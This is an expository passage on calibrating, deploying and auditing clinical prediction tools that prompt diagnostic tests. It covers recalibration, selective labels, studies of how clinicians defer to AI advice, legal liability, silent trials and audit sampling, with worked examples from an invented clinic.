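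When a hospital updates a model regularly, simple repairs often work at least as well as complex ones. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that refitting never outperformed recalibration and often needed much more data to match it. A statistician can choose between repairs with a closed testing procedure, which *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI* applies to two models that predict early death after heart valve replacement. The procedure, which does not include isotonic regression, compares the original model with a new intercept, then a new intercept and slope, then a full refit. The statistician accepts a more complex repair only if the data clearly support it.

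Whichever correction it chooses, the hospital should test it on patients whose results it did not use to make the correction. It should also redraw the curve near the threshold, because a correction that improves the predictions on average can still move patients across the threshold in the wrong direction.

### Scores that are only ranks

Some image models, such as AISmartDensity, give scores that a hospital can use only to rank patients. Even a score between 0 and 1 may not be a probability.

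To turn a score into a risk, the hospital needs past patients with both a score and a known result. It can fit a logistic or isotonic regression of the result on the score, then check the predicted risks on other patients. A single yield figure can't replace this step because it averages over patients with different risks. In ScreenTrustMRI, for example, MRI found cancer in 6.4% of the scans of women above the cut-off. A woman just above the cut-off probably has a lower risk than one with the highest score, but the average doesn't show how much lower.

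#### Risks stated by language models

A language model can state a patient's risk as a percentage. The simulations of MAI-DxO and the chest-pain agents tested whether models reached the right diagnosis, but a model that does so may still state poorly calibrated risks. Gray and colleagues argue that tools based on language models should express their confidence so that users know when to consult another source or an expert, but this helps only if the stated confidence is well calibrated.

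A hospital can check the predicted risks by giving the model past patients' records, cut off before the test, and comparing its predictions with the test results. It should run the model several times on each patient, because the predictions can vary. If the model predicts 4% in one run and 8% in the next, the patient is below the example clinic's threshold the first time and above it the second. Before applying logistic recalibration, the hospital also needs to replace predictions of 0% or 100% with slightly less extreme values, because the log odds of 0% and 100% are infinite. It should repeat the check whenever the vendor changes the model or someone rewrites the prompt, and it shouldn't compare predicted risks with a threshold until they have passed the check.

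### When only tested patients have results

Selective labels affect these checks as well as model training. They can make a correct model look wrong, and adjusting the model in response can make its predictions worse.

In the clinic's group of 1,000 patients with identical records, 60 of the 200 scanned patients and 40 of the 800 others had the disease. Suppose a new model gives all 1,000 a risk of 10%, which is the right average. It predicts 20 cases among the scanned patients, but the clinic observes 60. The observed-to-expected ratio is 3.0, so the model seems to understate risk by a factor of three.

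If the clinic corrected the intercept to fit the scanned patients, it would multiply everyone's odds by 3.9. A patient whose risk the model correctly put at 2% would then have a predicted risk of 7.3%, and the clinic would scan her at an expected loss of $836. Counting the unscanned patients as healthy would instead make the predictions too low. The ratio would be 0.6, and the correction would lower a 10% prediction to 6%, below the threshold.

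A calibration curve from tested patients therefore applies only to patients whom doctors would test anyway. That may be enough for a tool that advises doctors after they have decided to order a scan, but not for one that prompts new scans.

The clinic can check the predicted risks directly by scanning a random sample of the patients it would otherwise not scan. Suppose it scans 80 of the 800 unscanned patients and finds 4 cases. Each of the 80 represents 10 patients, so the clinic estimates 40 cases among the 800 and 100 among all 1,000. The model also predicted 100, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 1.0, and this estimate gives no reason to correct the model. But with only 4 cases in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.6. The clinic would have to scan more than 80 patients to rule out a serious understatement of risk.

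## How far clinicians defer to a suggestion, and what reduces it

A clinician usually makes the final decision about the test, even when the model's predictions are well calibrated. She may follow a wrong suggestion or ignore a right one, and a hospital that tries to prevent one mistake can easily cause more of the other.

### Two errors of deference and how to count them

Clinicians who rely too much on an ordering tool can order needless scans when the tool suggests them, or skip needed ones when it gives no alert. To measure this, researchers ask clinicians to make the same decision twice, once alone and once with the tool, and compare both answers with the right one. A harmful switch replaces a right decision with the tool's wrong one, and a helpful switch replaces a wrong decision with the tool's right one.

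Researchers often report harmful switches as a share of all decisions, but a harmful switch is possible only when the clinician is initially right and the tool is wrong. The share of those decisions that end in a harmful switch, which we can call the deference rate, is a better measure of how far clinicians defer.

Suppose the invented clinic's doctors decide whether to scan 1,000 patients, first alone and then with a tool that makes some mistakes:

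| | Needless scans added | Needed scans dropped |
|---|---|---|
| True risk of these patients | 4% | 30% |
| Doctor right and tool wrong | 100 patients | 20 patients |
| Harmful switches | 30 | 4 |
| Deference rate | 30% | 20% |
| Share of all 1,000 decisions | 3% | 0.4% |
| Cost to the clinic | $14,160 | $17,040 |

The doctors add needless scans far more often than they drop needed ones, but the four dropped scans cost more in total. Scanning a patient at 4% risk loses $472 on average, while failing to scan one at 30% gives up $4,260. A hospital should therefore count the two errors separately. It also has to judge each order by the patient's risk rather than the scan's result.

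### Experiments with wrong advice

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if a sample has too few tumour cells. The experts first judged the images without AI, then again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates on the screen. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing.

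AI advice can make clinicians' estimates more accurate on average and still move some of them to the wrong side of a decision threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert whose unaided estimate was on the correct side of the cut-off followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, an expert followed it from the wrong side to the correct one. With the AI's help, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when experts had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image.

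There were 19 harmful switches both with and without the ten-second limit, but the limit made the resulting estimates worse. They were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 switches may be ordinary inconsistency between readings.

A trial of an AI model for lung pathology had a far lower rate. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists read 658 cases both with and without the model, with a four-week gap between readings. This produced 5,264 pairs of diagnoses, and only 12 of them (0.2%) were harmful switches. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) also found few in 1,300 readings of ear images by specialists and residents:

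| | Decision | Harmful switches | Helpful switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Tumour cells above or below 25% | 38 of 560 (7%) | 29 (5%) |
| Guo and colleagues | Lung tumour diagnosis | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) | 473 (9%) |
| Ear study | Ear disease diagnosis | At most 13 of 1,300 (1%) | 379 (29%) |

Clinicians sometimes went from right to wrong even when the advice was correct. In another 20 pairs in the lung trial, the pathologist was right alone and wrong with the model, although the model was right. In the ear study, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, and in 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with their correct first answer.

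#### Why the rates differ

The lung trial's 0.2% is the product of three rates:

- The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 pairs, or 2.3%.
- In 34 of those 120, or 28%, the pathologist was right alone.
- In 12 of those 34, or 35%, the pathologist gave the model's wrong answer when using it.

The deference rate was therefore 35%, although 34 chances to defer are too few for a precise estimate. Harmful switches were rare mainly because the model was rarely wrong. If it had been wrong in 20% of cases and the other two rates had stayed the same, harmful switches would have occurred in 2% of cases.

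Rosbach and colleagues' AI made more mistakes, with substantial errors in about half of its results. They had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images but also used it on images from other collections. The form of the answer probably mattered as well. An expert estimating a percentage can move part of the way towards the AI's estimate, whereas a pathologist choosing between two diagnoses has to abandon her own to follow the AI. The experts gave nearly equal weight to their own estimates (0.55) and the AI's (0.44). If an expert thinks 30% of the cells are tumour cells and the AI's estimate is 15%, splitting the difference gives 22.5%, which is below the cut-off.

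A hospital shouldn't expect a rate as low as 0.2% from an ordering tool, because most alerts for an uncommon disease are false alarms. EchoNext's developer calculated that if 5% of the population had a leaking valve, 84% of flagged patients would not have one. Many of those patients may still warrant a scan, but clinicians will see many more wrong suggestions than in the lung trial. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones.

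#### Both errors in one experiment

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured errors in both directions. They gave 259 US clinicians written cases based on real patients with trouble breathing. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. The clinicians decided whether to give the standard treatment for each condition, working alone on three cases and with an AI model on six. The model scored each condition from 0 to 100.

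When the model's scores were wrong, clinicians who saw them made the right treatment decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working alone. They treated 55% of patients who didn't have the condition, compared with 40%, and failed to treat 41% of those who did, compared with 31%. If clinicians respond to advice about tests in the same way, a tool that overestimates risk for some patients and underestimates it for others will cause both overtesting and undertesting.

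Less experienced clinicians tend to defer more. In this experiment, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, participants with more years of experience relied less on the AI. But inexperienced clinicians also have the most to gain from good advice, which is a reason not to keep such tools from them. In the lung trial, the model raised junior pathologists' accuracy by 12.5 points and senior pathologists' by 4.4.

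### Learning from what happens to patients

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with 223 physicians to test whether doctors stop trusting a bad tool once they see how their patients do. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an invented drug. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

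| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Not very sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 70 out of 100 | 68 |
| Judged effectiveness, "not very sensitive" | 51 | 47 |
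| Correct answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

After 60 patients, the physicians still believed that the drug worked better in the group the AI had favoured. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked. One reason may be that they treated most of the "highly sensitive" patients and then saw most of them recover, which would have happened anyway. In the first experiment, neither their general attitudes towards AI nor their views of this AI's reliability made a clear difference. The researchers did not measure these in the second.

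It was reasonable for the physicians to follow the labels at first, because they knew nothing else about the disease and had not been told whether the AI was reliable. But that doesn't explain why they misjudged the drug after seeing the results. Vinas and colleagues' experiment was artificial, and it studied decisions about treatment, not testing. Learning from experience should be even harder with tests. The physicians in the experiment saw an outcome for every patient, treated or not, while a doctor who skips a scan because the predicted risk is low may never find out whether the patient had the disease.

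### What doctors do with real test orders

The three studies in the table of switches measured diagnoses, and the experiments by Jabbour and Vinas measured treatment. The trials of ECG alerts and imaging rules counted real test orders, but they compared totals between groups. They can't show how often a doctor changed a right decision to a wrong one, because nobody recorded what the doctor would have ordered without the tool.

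EAGLE showed no sign that doctors skipped scans because they got no alert. Its published rates imply that about 17% of unflagged patients in each group had an echocardiogram. However, doctors got an email only when the result was positive. Negative results were in the patient's record, but *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* found that doctors rarely opened the report there. A tool that displays "low risk" beside every unflagged patient's name might have a different effect. Doctors could also have dropped some needed scans and ordered as many others instead, which would leave the rates equal.

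For prompted scans, the larger problem in EAGLE was that doctors often did not act, since half of the flagged patients had no echocardiogram.

### When ignoring the tool is the mistake

In the lung trial, pathologists made many more errors by not following the model's good advice than by following its bad advice. In 797 pairs, the pathologist was wrong without the model and the model was right. With the model's help, the pathologist gave the right answer in 473 of these pairs but was still wrong in the other 324, which is 27 times the number of pairs in which the pathologist switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

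Clinicians in the ear study were also usually wrong when they overrode the AI. They rejected its advice 104 times and made the right final diagnosis in only 33 cases. Specialists were right in 11 of 26, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in 8 of 48. Both tools were more accurate than the clinicians using them, so an override was more likely to be wrong than it would be with a weaker tool.

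#### Why EAGLE's doctors did not act

After EAGLE, researchers interviewed 29 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from ten of its care teams: the five that had ordered the suggested echocardiogram most often and the five that had ordered it least often. The interviewers didn't know which group a team was in, and the two groups gave broadly similar views.

Some of the clinicians' reasons for overriding an alert concerned the patient. The patient might already have known heart disease or need cancer treatment more urgently, and one had end-stage liver failure. Other clinicians had no clear guidance on whether to repeat the scan for a patient who had already had one. These can be good reasons, and they often depend on information that the ECG algorithm did not have.

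Other reasons had little to do with whether the patient needed the scan:

- The alert arrived by email, outside the patient's record and often between visits. One clinician described the result as an extra half-hour phone call that there was no time for.
- It went to the primary care team even when an emergency department had ordered the ECG, so clinicians weren't sure whose job it was to follow up.
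- Repeated reminders made it hard to tell which alerts they had already dealt with.
- Some worried about the patient's bill, or about delaying scans for people who needed them more urgently.
- Some found the result awkward to explain. One imagined a patient asking how such a good doctor could have missed the problem.

Irrelevant alerts can also lead doctors to ignore useful ones. A clinician who had received alerts about patients with known heart disease said, "After the first couple of doing that, I started almost disregarding." Even without a more accurate model, a hospital could prevent many such alerts by first checking for known heart disease and recent echocardiograms. It could also send each alert to whoever ordered the ECG, ideally while the patient is still there.

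These interviews took place after the trial and relied on clinicians' memories, so they can't show how many of the missing scans each reason explains.

#### What doctors know that the model does not

Ribers and Ullrich (2024), in *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making*, measured the value of doctors' own information in treating Danish patients with suspected urinary infections. A laboratory takes about three days to confirm an infection, so doctors must decide whether to prescribe antibiotics before they have the result. They prescribed them immediately for 61% of infected patients and 26% of uninfected ones. Every patient in the study had a laboratory result, so the researchers could check every decision without the problem of selective labels, but the data excluded patients whose doctors sent no sample.

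Their model used 1,557 pieces of information from national records, including past illnesses, prescriptions, income and household members. Its AUROC was 72%. Letting the model decide for everyone did no better than leaving the decisions to the doctors. What worked in a simulation was to divide the patients by predicted risk:

1. If the risk is low, wait for the laboratory result.
2. If the risk is high, prescribe at once.
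3. If the risk is in between, let the doctor decide.

This rule would decide 47.2% of cases and leave the rest to doctors. It would reduce needless prescriptions by 20.3% without treating fewer infected patients. The doctors' advantage over the model was greatest at intermediate risk, where they also used quick in-clinic tests, such as urine dipsticks, the most. They were acting on symptoms and test results that were not in the model's data.

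The 20.3% figure is based on the assumption that doctors would always follow the rule, but the trials of alerts give little reason to expect this. The data are also from 2010 to 2012, and a model that could read the dipstick result and the doctor's notes might reduce the doctors' advantage. Still, the study suggests that an ordering tool should make firm suggestions only when the predicted risk is very high or very low.

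A doctor's own information can be worth a lot even when the model is well calibrated. The invented clinic had a group of 1,000 patients with identical records, but the 200 who looked ill had a 30% risk and the other 800 had a 5% risk. The model gave them all the average risk of 10%. A doctor who followed it would scan all 1,000, for a total gain of $620,000, whereas scanning only the 200 who looked ill would bring a gain of $852,000.

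### The legal motive

A doctor who overrides an alert may also worry about what a court will think if she turns out to be wrong. A 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI* tested how jurors might react. The researchers recruited more than 1,300 members of the public and had them read about a radiologist whom a patient or family was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist:

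| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found what he missed. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms removed this effect in the brain bleed case but only slightly reduced it in the cancer case. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people may think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

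These results give doctors a reason to defer to the tool whether or not it gives an alert. Ordering a suggested scan protects a doctor from being accused of ignoring a warning. If the tool gives no alert and rarely misses disease, skipping the scan also looks easier to defend. But every participant read about a missed disease, so the study can't show how jurors would weigh the harm of needless scans.

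Fear of a lawsuit can lower a doctor's personal threshold. If a doctor at the invented clinic dreaded missing a case as much as the clinic valued finding one, her threshold would be 3.3%. She would then also scan the patients at 4% risk, which would cost the clinic $94,400 for every 1,000 patients. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Bernstein raised this concern and that there are few legal precedents. Real juries hear evidence and deliberate, so the percentages are a better guide to what doctors may fear than to how a case would end.

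The cases also involved reading a scan rather than deciding whether to order one. A doctor who declines to order an echocardiogram after an alert can point to the patient's history, a recent scan or the price of the test, and jurors might find these reasons more convincing than a radiologist's explanation for missing something on an image.

The results suggest that a hospital should record its tool's error rates among its own patients. In the EchoNext example, a doctor could explain that 84% of flagged patients don't have a leaking valve, but she could not use the low miss rate among unflagged patients to justify skipping a scan, since EchoNext is not cleared for that use.

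### Asking the clinician to commit first

If a doctor writes down her own judgement before seeing the tool's prediction, the tool can't influence that first answer. This could make her more willing to question a wrong prediction, but it could also make her stick with her own wrong answer.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 US doctors and a customized version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. Others first answered without AI, then revised their answers with its help. All the doctors worked on written cases, and blinded graders scored their answers.

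Doctors scored 75% without AI, 85% when they saw the AI's answer first, and 82% when they gave their own answer first. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. But on the parts that matter most for ordering tests, the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9% higher than those who answered first. When doctors answered first, the AI's help raised this part of the score in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%.

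This is weaker evidence than it seems against having doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The AI alone scored 87%, so following it was a good strategy, and the trial did not test how doctors handle bad advice. The AI was also less independent when it went second, because it could see the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. A hospital can avoid this by having the AI finish its assessment before it receives the doctor's.

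Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's result may also protect doctors legally. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study from March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors considered two versions of the same brain bleed case. The radiologist reached the wrong conclusion in both. Nearly 75% of participants found that he had failed in his duty when he looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when he read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. However, the second reading takes time, and hospitals often buy these tools to save time.

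When a tool prompts tests, the doctor has often decided before the alert arrives, as in EAGLE, so the hospital would only need to record her decision. For example, the order screen could ask for her estimate of the patient's risk before showing the model's. This would take a few seconds and give the hospital the before-and-after data it needs to measure deference. The case for having doctors commit first is strongest when alerts are often wrong and doctors have useful information of their own, which is common with ordering tools, but these experiments did not test this approach on real orders.

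### A probability instead of a command

"Order an echocardiogram" gives a doctor a choice between obeying and refusing. A predicted risk gives her something she can combine with what she knows. Take the invented clinic's group of 1,000 again, where the model predicts a 10% risk for everyone. Of the 100 patients with the disease, 60 look ill, compared with 140 of the 900 without it. Looking ill is therefore 3.9 times as common among patients with the disease:

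(60/100) / (140/900) = 3.9

A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9. For a patient who looks ill, the doctor multiplies the odds by 3.9 and gets 0.43, or a 30% risk. For a patient who doesn't, she multiplies them by (40/100) / (760/900), or 0.47, and the risk falls to 5%. She would scan the first patient and not the second, whereas a command to scan would have been the same for both.

Few doctors will do this arithmetic during a visit, and they often misjudge probabilities even without a model. They may also count the same evidence twice, for example by raising their risk estimate because of a high troponin level that the model has already used. The screen should therefore list the main information behind the prediction.

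There are good reasons to show clinicians probabilities, but probabilities alone don't prevent overreliance. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians saw scores from 0 to 100 with no instruction to treat, and wrong scores still made their decisions worse. No one in the experiment received commands, so it doesn't show whether commands would have done more harm.

A practical compromise is to show the predicted risk next to the clinic's threshold, for example "predicted risk 10%; we usually scan above 6.6%". The doctor can then tell a close call, such as a patient at 7%, from a clear case, such as a patient at 30%.

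### Explanations and stated uncertainty

Clinicians can follow a wrong prediction even when they see an explanation that should help them spot the error. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, the screen marked the cells that the AI had detected and showed example images to explain its reasoning, but the experts still made 38 harmful switches. All of the experts saw the explanations, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have made more harmful switches without them.

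An ordering tool may help doctors more by showing what information the model did not use than by highlighting the part of the ECG that most affected the score. A doctor who reads "This prediction does not take last month's echocardiogram into account" can see why she might reasonably disagree. A highlighted ECG is harder to check, especially if the model responds to patterns that cardiologists can't see. The EAGLE interviews support showing what the model did not use, since many of the good reasons for overriding an alert concerned the patient's history.

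Showing clinicians the model's uncertainty could help them decide when to look more carefully. In the lung trial, all 120 of the model's errors were in the roughly one-third of cases where it was least confident. Pathologists using the model still gave about 190 wrong diagnoses in the other cases, where it was always right. They never saw the confidence figures, which might have reduced both kinds of mistake by encouraging them to rely on the model in the confident cases and question it in the others. However, the researchers divided the cases by confidence only afterwards, and at another hospital a model's errors may not all be in the low-confidence cases.

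A general warning is easier to give. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified images of tissue samples with help from a simulated AI that was wrong on 10 of 60 images, then classified more without it. Warning people that the AI could make mistakes reduced how much of its bias they picked up. But a general warning doesn't help a doctor identify which predictions to doubt, and it could make her ignore more of the good ones. With an ordering tool, it would be better to name the known weak points, such as patients with pacemakers if the model does badly on their ECGs.

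### A tool that abstains when unsure

If a tool can detect which of its predictions are likely to be wrong, it could withhold them and leave those decisions to the clinician, an approach called selective prediction. Researchers have often estimated its benefit by assuming that clinicians who get no prediction will decide as they would have without the tool.

Jabbour and colleagues' experiment tested this assumption. Of the 259 clinicians, 125 saw all of the model's predictions. For the other 134, a message saying that the model "defers to you" replaced the predictions that were likely to do harm. These were the results for the conditions with such predictions:

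| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decision | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated, although the patient did not have the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated, although the patient had the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions reduced needless treatment to the rate without AI. But clinicians missed 42% of the patients who needed treatment, about the same share as when they saw wrong predictions and 11 percentage points more than when they worked alone. The researchers compared each AI group with unaided decisions, not with the other AI groups, so the gain in accuracy from 50% to 55% is less certain than the rise in missed cases.

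Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. They may also have paid more attention to the conditions the model did score. To prevent the first mistake, the researchers had every clinician in this group confirm before starting that a withheld prediction meant the model "may or may not believe" that the patient had the condition. A similar notice in a hospital's training course is therefore unlikely to be enough.

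The trade-off would hurt the invented clinic, where missing one patient with the disease is about as bad as ordering 14 needless scans. If doctors there responded to a withheld prediction as these clinicians did, abstaining would prevent most of the needless scans but leave the missed cases. Real tools would also abstain less accurately, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and could withhold every wrong prediction. Only about 11% of the predictions they withheld were right.

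This matters for the kinds of patients doctors have almost never tested, for whom the tool should show no prediction. A doctor could find an empty space on the screen reassuring, so the tool could instead prompt her to enter her own estimate of the risk and then show the clinic's threshold. That would make her consider the disease, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a prompt.

Practice with AI may also help. Withholding predictions raised the share of missed cases by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used a decision support tool before, and by 13 points among those who hadn't. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of experience, age and profession.

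## Auditing the tool in use and meeting legal duties

Doctors may defer to a tool more as they get used to it, or start ignoring its alerts. The patients also change, and so do the machines that supply the tool's data. Good results before launch are therefore weak evidence of how well the tool works two years later. A hospital needs a way to notice when the predictions or the orders start to go wrong, and it has to plan this before launch because it can't recover some of the information afterwards.

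### A silent trial before launch

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the tool runs on real patients but the people treating them don't see its predictions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in the British National Health Service. Software read incoming chest X-rays, and the hospital hid the output from radiologists and other clinicians, then reviewed it afterwards. The results helped the team choose the software's settings and prepare its safety case, a document explaining why a system is safe enough to use.

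Many of the faults a silent trial finds are mundane. For example, a model developed on complete records may run before the blood results arrive. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends checking whether the data are available, how long a prediction takes, how often inputs are missing and how often the model can't handle a patient. It also recommends checking calibration, both overall and by patient group. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds stress tests with difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants. It also says that in the US an ethics board must decide whether the software counts as a medical device, even though nobody acts on its output.

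Suppose the invented clinic sees 1,000 patients a month. Within a few weeks, it can check whether the model puts about 20% of them above the 6.6% threshold, as expected. Checking calibration takes longer. In four months the clinic would see 4,000 patients, about 200 of them with the disease, but doctors would scan only some of the 4,000. A silent trial doesn't solve this problem of selective labels, so the clinic should also scan a random sample of patients during the trial. It should record what doctors order too, because this is its last chance to see how they choose patients without the tool.

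If the disease takes years to show its effects, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome correlated with the one that matters. A silent trial can't measure how doctors will respond to the predictions. Similarly, *High Time for Pathology AI* says a hospital can measure workload and reporting times only once people use the tool. After the silent trial, it makes sense to launch in one or two departments first.

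*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals put models into use, found that silent trials vary widely in method and that healthcare has no formal guidance for them. A hospital should therefore write down the trial's length and pass marks before starting, or it may be tempted to accept whatever the trial shows.

It also has to decide what to do when the model puts a patient's risk at 30% and the doctor, who cannot see the prediction, sends him home. If the doctor were alerted, the trial would no longer be silent. A reasonable compromise is to keep the trial short and have a senior doctor review the unscanned high-risk patients as soon as it ends.

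### What to record for every patient

The record has to cover patients who got no alert as well as those who got one. Otherwise the hospital can't calculate how many cases the tool misses.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Model version and the threshold in force | Telling the effect of an update from a change in the patients |
| Every input, with its time, and every missing input | Finding a broken data feed or a new blood analyser |
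| Predicted risk, and whether the doctor saw it | Separating silent, withheld and displayed predictions |
| The doctor's own estimate, if the screen asks for it first | Measuring how far doctors defer |
| The order, or the reason for not ordering | Telling sound overrides from ignored alerts |
| Test result and any confirming test | Correcting the errors of the first test |
| Later diagnoses, hospital admissions and deaths | Finding disease in patients whom nobody tested |

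A reason for an override is useful only if doctors can give it quickly. *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism* (Walsh, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert that records reasons as part of the doctor's response. A model estimates a hospital patient's risk of a blood clot from 25 routine facts. If the risk is above 3.6% and the patient has neither an order for a preventive drug nor a recorded reason to avoid one, the alert appears when the doctor opens the order screen. The doctor can order the drug, disagree, record a temporary or permanent reason against it, or say that the patient already has suitable protection. The alert is for a drug, but the same choices would work for a scan, with reasons such as "recent scan" and "too frail for treatment".

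### How the misses disappear from the data

Once doctors follow a tool, most new test results come from patients it flagged, so the hospital learns a lot about the tool's false alarms but almost nothing about the cases it misses.

Suppose the invented clinic scans every flagged patient and nobody else, and further tests correct any errors in the scans. After a year, family doctors start referring patients later in their illness. Below the threshold, the actual risks rise to two and a half times the predictions, so patients with a predicted risk of 1% have an actual risk of 2.5%, and those with a predicted risk of 4% have an actual risk of 10%. The predictions above the threshold are still accurate.

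| Per 1,000 patients | At launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among the 200 flagged patients | 36 | 36 |
| Cases among the 800 others | 14 | 35 |
| Share of all cases that the tool flags | 72% | 51% |
| Yield in the clinic's records | 18% | 18% |
| Share of recorded cases that the tool flagged | 100% | 100% |

The clinic can see only the last two rows, which haven't changed. Yet each month it now fails to scan 200 patients whose real risk is 10%, at a cost of $620 each, or $124,000 in total. Retraining on these records could make the problem worse. If the developer counted unscanned patients as healthy, the next version would be trained to predict no risk for all 800 patients below the threshold.

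Doctors still scan some patients who had no alert, as they did in EAGLE. A hospital should closely track the rate of disease among these patients, because a rise is an early warning. But their doctors had a reason to scan them, so their rate can't be used to estimate the rate among everyone else below the threshold.

### An audit sample at the invented clinic

To find out what it is missing, the clinic can scan some patients below the threshold whom it chooses at random. It takes 200 from the patients at a predicted 1% and 100 from those at 4%. That is slightly more from the 4% group than its share of patients, since an error near the threshold is more likely to change a decision. The mean predicted risk is 2%, and the expected number of cases is:

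200 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.04 = 6

If the clinic finds about 6 cases, it has no reason to change the model. If it finds 15, the real risk in the sample is about 5%, and the model is seriously underpredicting. If the model were correct, fewer than one audit in 500 would find 15 or more cases.

The clinic has to look at the two groups separately, because the risk in one group could be above the 6.6% threshold even though the average is 5%. If 10 of the 15 cases are among the 100 patients with a predicted risk of 4%, the real risk in that group is about 10%, and the clinic should be scanning those patients. With only 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 17%, so it would be sensible to scan another random sample from this group before recalibrating. In the meantime, the clinic could offer scans to everyone with a predicted risk of 4% or above.

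The clinic should decide in advance how many cases will trigger action. Eleven is a reasonable number:

| Real risk compared with the prediction | Cases expected in the sample | Chance of finding 11 or more |
|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 6 | 4% |
| 1.5 times | 9 | 29% |
| 2 times | 12 | 65% |
| 2.5 times | 15 | 88% |

An audit of this size will usually catch a large error but miss a moderate one. Even if it finds exactly the 6 cases predicted, the real risk could still be twice as high as predicted.

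To learn how many of the 300 patients have the disease, the clinic should confirm every positive scan with further tests. Counting positive scans is not enough because the scan has 90% specificity, so about 35 scans will be positive if 6 patients have the disease and about 42 if 15 do. The clinic should also follow the patients with negative scans, because the scan misses one case in ten.

#### What the sample costs

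The 300 scans cost $300,000. If the model is right, about 29 false positives will add $58,800 and finding about five cases will offset $108,000, for a net cost of $250,800. If there are 15 cases, the net cost falls to $87,000 because more patients benefit from the scan.

The error in the example costs the clinic about $1.5 million a year, so a yearly audit is worth its price if it has at least about a one in six chance of catching such an error a year earlier than the clinic otherwise would. A clinic with a tenth of the patients would lose a tenth as much from the same error but would need just as large an audit sample, so small hospitals have good reason to run audits together.

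Taking more patients from near the threshold makes the audit cheaper and more sensitive. With 100 patients from the 1% group and 200 from the 4% group, the net cost for a correct model would be $196,200. The clinic would expect to find 9 cases if the model were correct and 22 or 23 if it had the error above. To estimate how many cases it misses overall, the clinic would then have to weight each group by its real share of patients.

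#### When the test can injure the patient

An extra MRI or ultrasound is a fairly small burden on a patient, but a catheterization can injure her. If her predicted risk is 1%, she has little to gain from it, and the hospital would be risking harm to her mainly to protect future patients. This is effectively research, so it requires an ethics committee's approval and her informed consent. Many committees would reasonably refuse.

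If people who consent are at higher risk than those who decline, as may have happened in ScreenTrustMRI, a sound model can appear to underpredict risk in the sample.
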